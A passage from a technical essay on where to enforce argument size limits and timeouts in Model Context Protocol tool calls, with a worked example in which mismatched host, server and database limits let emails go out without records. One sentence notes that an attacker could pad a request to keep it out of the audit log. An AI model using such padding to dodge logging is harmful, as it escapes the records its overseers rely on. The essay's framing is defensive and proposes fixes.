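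The list gives no maximum size for arguments. A developer could reasonably read "validate all tool inputs" as including a size check, but another could check only the types and claim to comply. Developers may also fail to follow a written requirement, and few repositories in the search of public MCP code contained any of the limits being checked for.

Large arguments make some of the client's duties impractical. A 512 KB argument contains about 85,000 words, which would take a user nearly six hours to read at 240 words a minute. If a user has to approve the text before the client sends it, the limit may need to be a few pages. For many audits, the host could log the tool's name, the argument's length and a checksum instead of another full copy.

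A host's timeout isn't enough either, because it ends the host's wait but can't force the server to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client can cancel a streamed call by closing the stream, and the server should then stop work "as soon as practical". In Anthropic's programmatic calling, code that waits about four minutes for the host to return a result receives a timeout error, and Claude typically retries. Two copies of a ten-year date query could then be running at once, so the tool server needs its own time limit.

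A gateway, a separate server that passes requests between clients and tool servers, can do some of the checks. The announcement of the new version says gateways can count calls by method and tool name from the HTTP headers, without parsing the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server's operator can also mark an argument in the schema so that the client copies its value into a header. If the radius is written as a whole number and the operator marks it, the gateway can refuse a value of 20,000 before the tool server parses the request.

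As with tool names, a direct client could put one value in the header and another in the body, and MCP requires any server that processes the body to reject the mismatch. Marking a long text argument would be a mistake, because the header adds a second copy of the text and many web servers accept only a few kilobytes of headers.

### How mismatched limits can lose a record

Dividing the work creates its own risk, because limits that look sensible separately may be incompatible. Suppose an agent emails reports to a company's clients through a tool server. The host accepts arguments up to 1 MB, and the server accepts up to 4 MB. After sending each email, the server saves the full text in a database that accepts records up to 400 KB.

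The model writes a 500 KB report. The report passes the host's and the server's checks, and the server emails it to the client. The database then rejects the entry for that email, so the company has no record of sending the report.

The server may now return an error because saving the record failed. The model could reasonably conclude that the email didn't go out, and send it again. After three retries, the client has four copies and the database still has no record. A check for duplicates wouldn't help if it searched the same database.

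Ignoring the small amount of other data in each record, the outcomes are:

| Size of the report | Sent through the host | Sent by a direct client |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 KB | Email and record | Email and record |
| Over 400 KB, up to 1 MB | Email but no record | Email but no record |
| Over 1 MB, up to 4 MB | Host refuses the call | Email but no record |
| Over 4 MB | Host refuses the call | Server refuses the call |

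Tests of each component alone would find nothing wrong, since each one enforces its own limit correctly. An attacker who discovered the gap could avoid the audit trail by adding enough filler to a harmful request to keep it out of the database.

Setting all three limits to 400 KB wouldn't quite fix this. The record also contains details such as the recipient and the date, and escaping the text in JSON makes it longer. If the database accepts D, the other fields take h and encoding multiplies the text's length by up to e, the largest safe argument is

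(D − h) / e.

With 10 KB of other fields and an expansion of 10%, the limit is 390 / 1.1, or about 355 KB. The server should apply this limit before it sends the email. The host can apply it too, so that an oversized call never reaches the server. But the host's developer may not know the database's limit unless the tool's schema or description includes it.

A lower limit would block reports that the email system could deliver. The server could instead keep the full text in file storage and save a reference to it in the database, which would keep the database record short however long the report is.

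The order of the steps also matters. The server can save a record marked "pending", send the email, and then mark the record as complete. If the database rejects the pending record, the server doesn't send the email. If the server crashes halfway through, somebody can use the pending record to find the interrupted task.

Retries need separate protection. OpenAI advises developers to design calls so that a retry doesn't repeat an unsafe side effect. For example, the host could give an email an identifier and reuse it on every retry. A server that has already recorded the identifier would return the earlier result instead of sending the email again.

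### What evidence could settle the question of enforcement

For a single deployment, developers can test the whole chain by making harmless calls just below and just above each limit, then checking after each call whether the action happened and whether a complete record exists. This test would expose the missing record on the first call over 400 KB.

Resolving the general disagreement requires comparing the places where limits can be enforced. Researchers could run the same attacks with limits only in the host, only in the tool server, and in both, then measure token use, memory use, stored data and failed legitimate tasks. The attacks would have to come from both direct clients and malicious tools, since leaving out either would favour one side.

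Operators of tool servers could also publish how many oversized requests come from agents and how many from direct clients. If a server behind a login received almost all of them from known hosts, a check in those hosts would prevent most of the load they cause, but a public server can't rely on its callers to run such a check.

Some of the disagreement is about who pays, and measurements can't settle that. The host's operator pays for the model's tokens, and the tool server's operator pays for the server's memory. When the host and the server are run by different companies, neither company has much reason to enforce a limit that mainly saves the other money.
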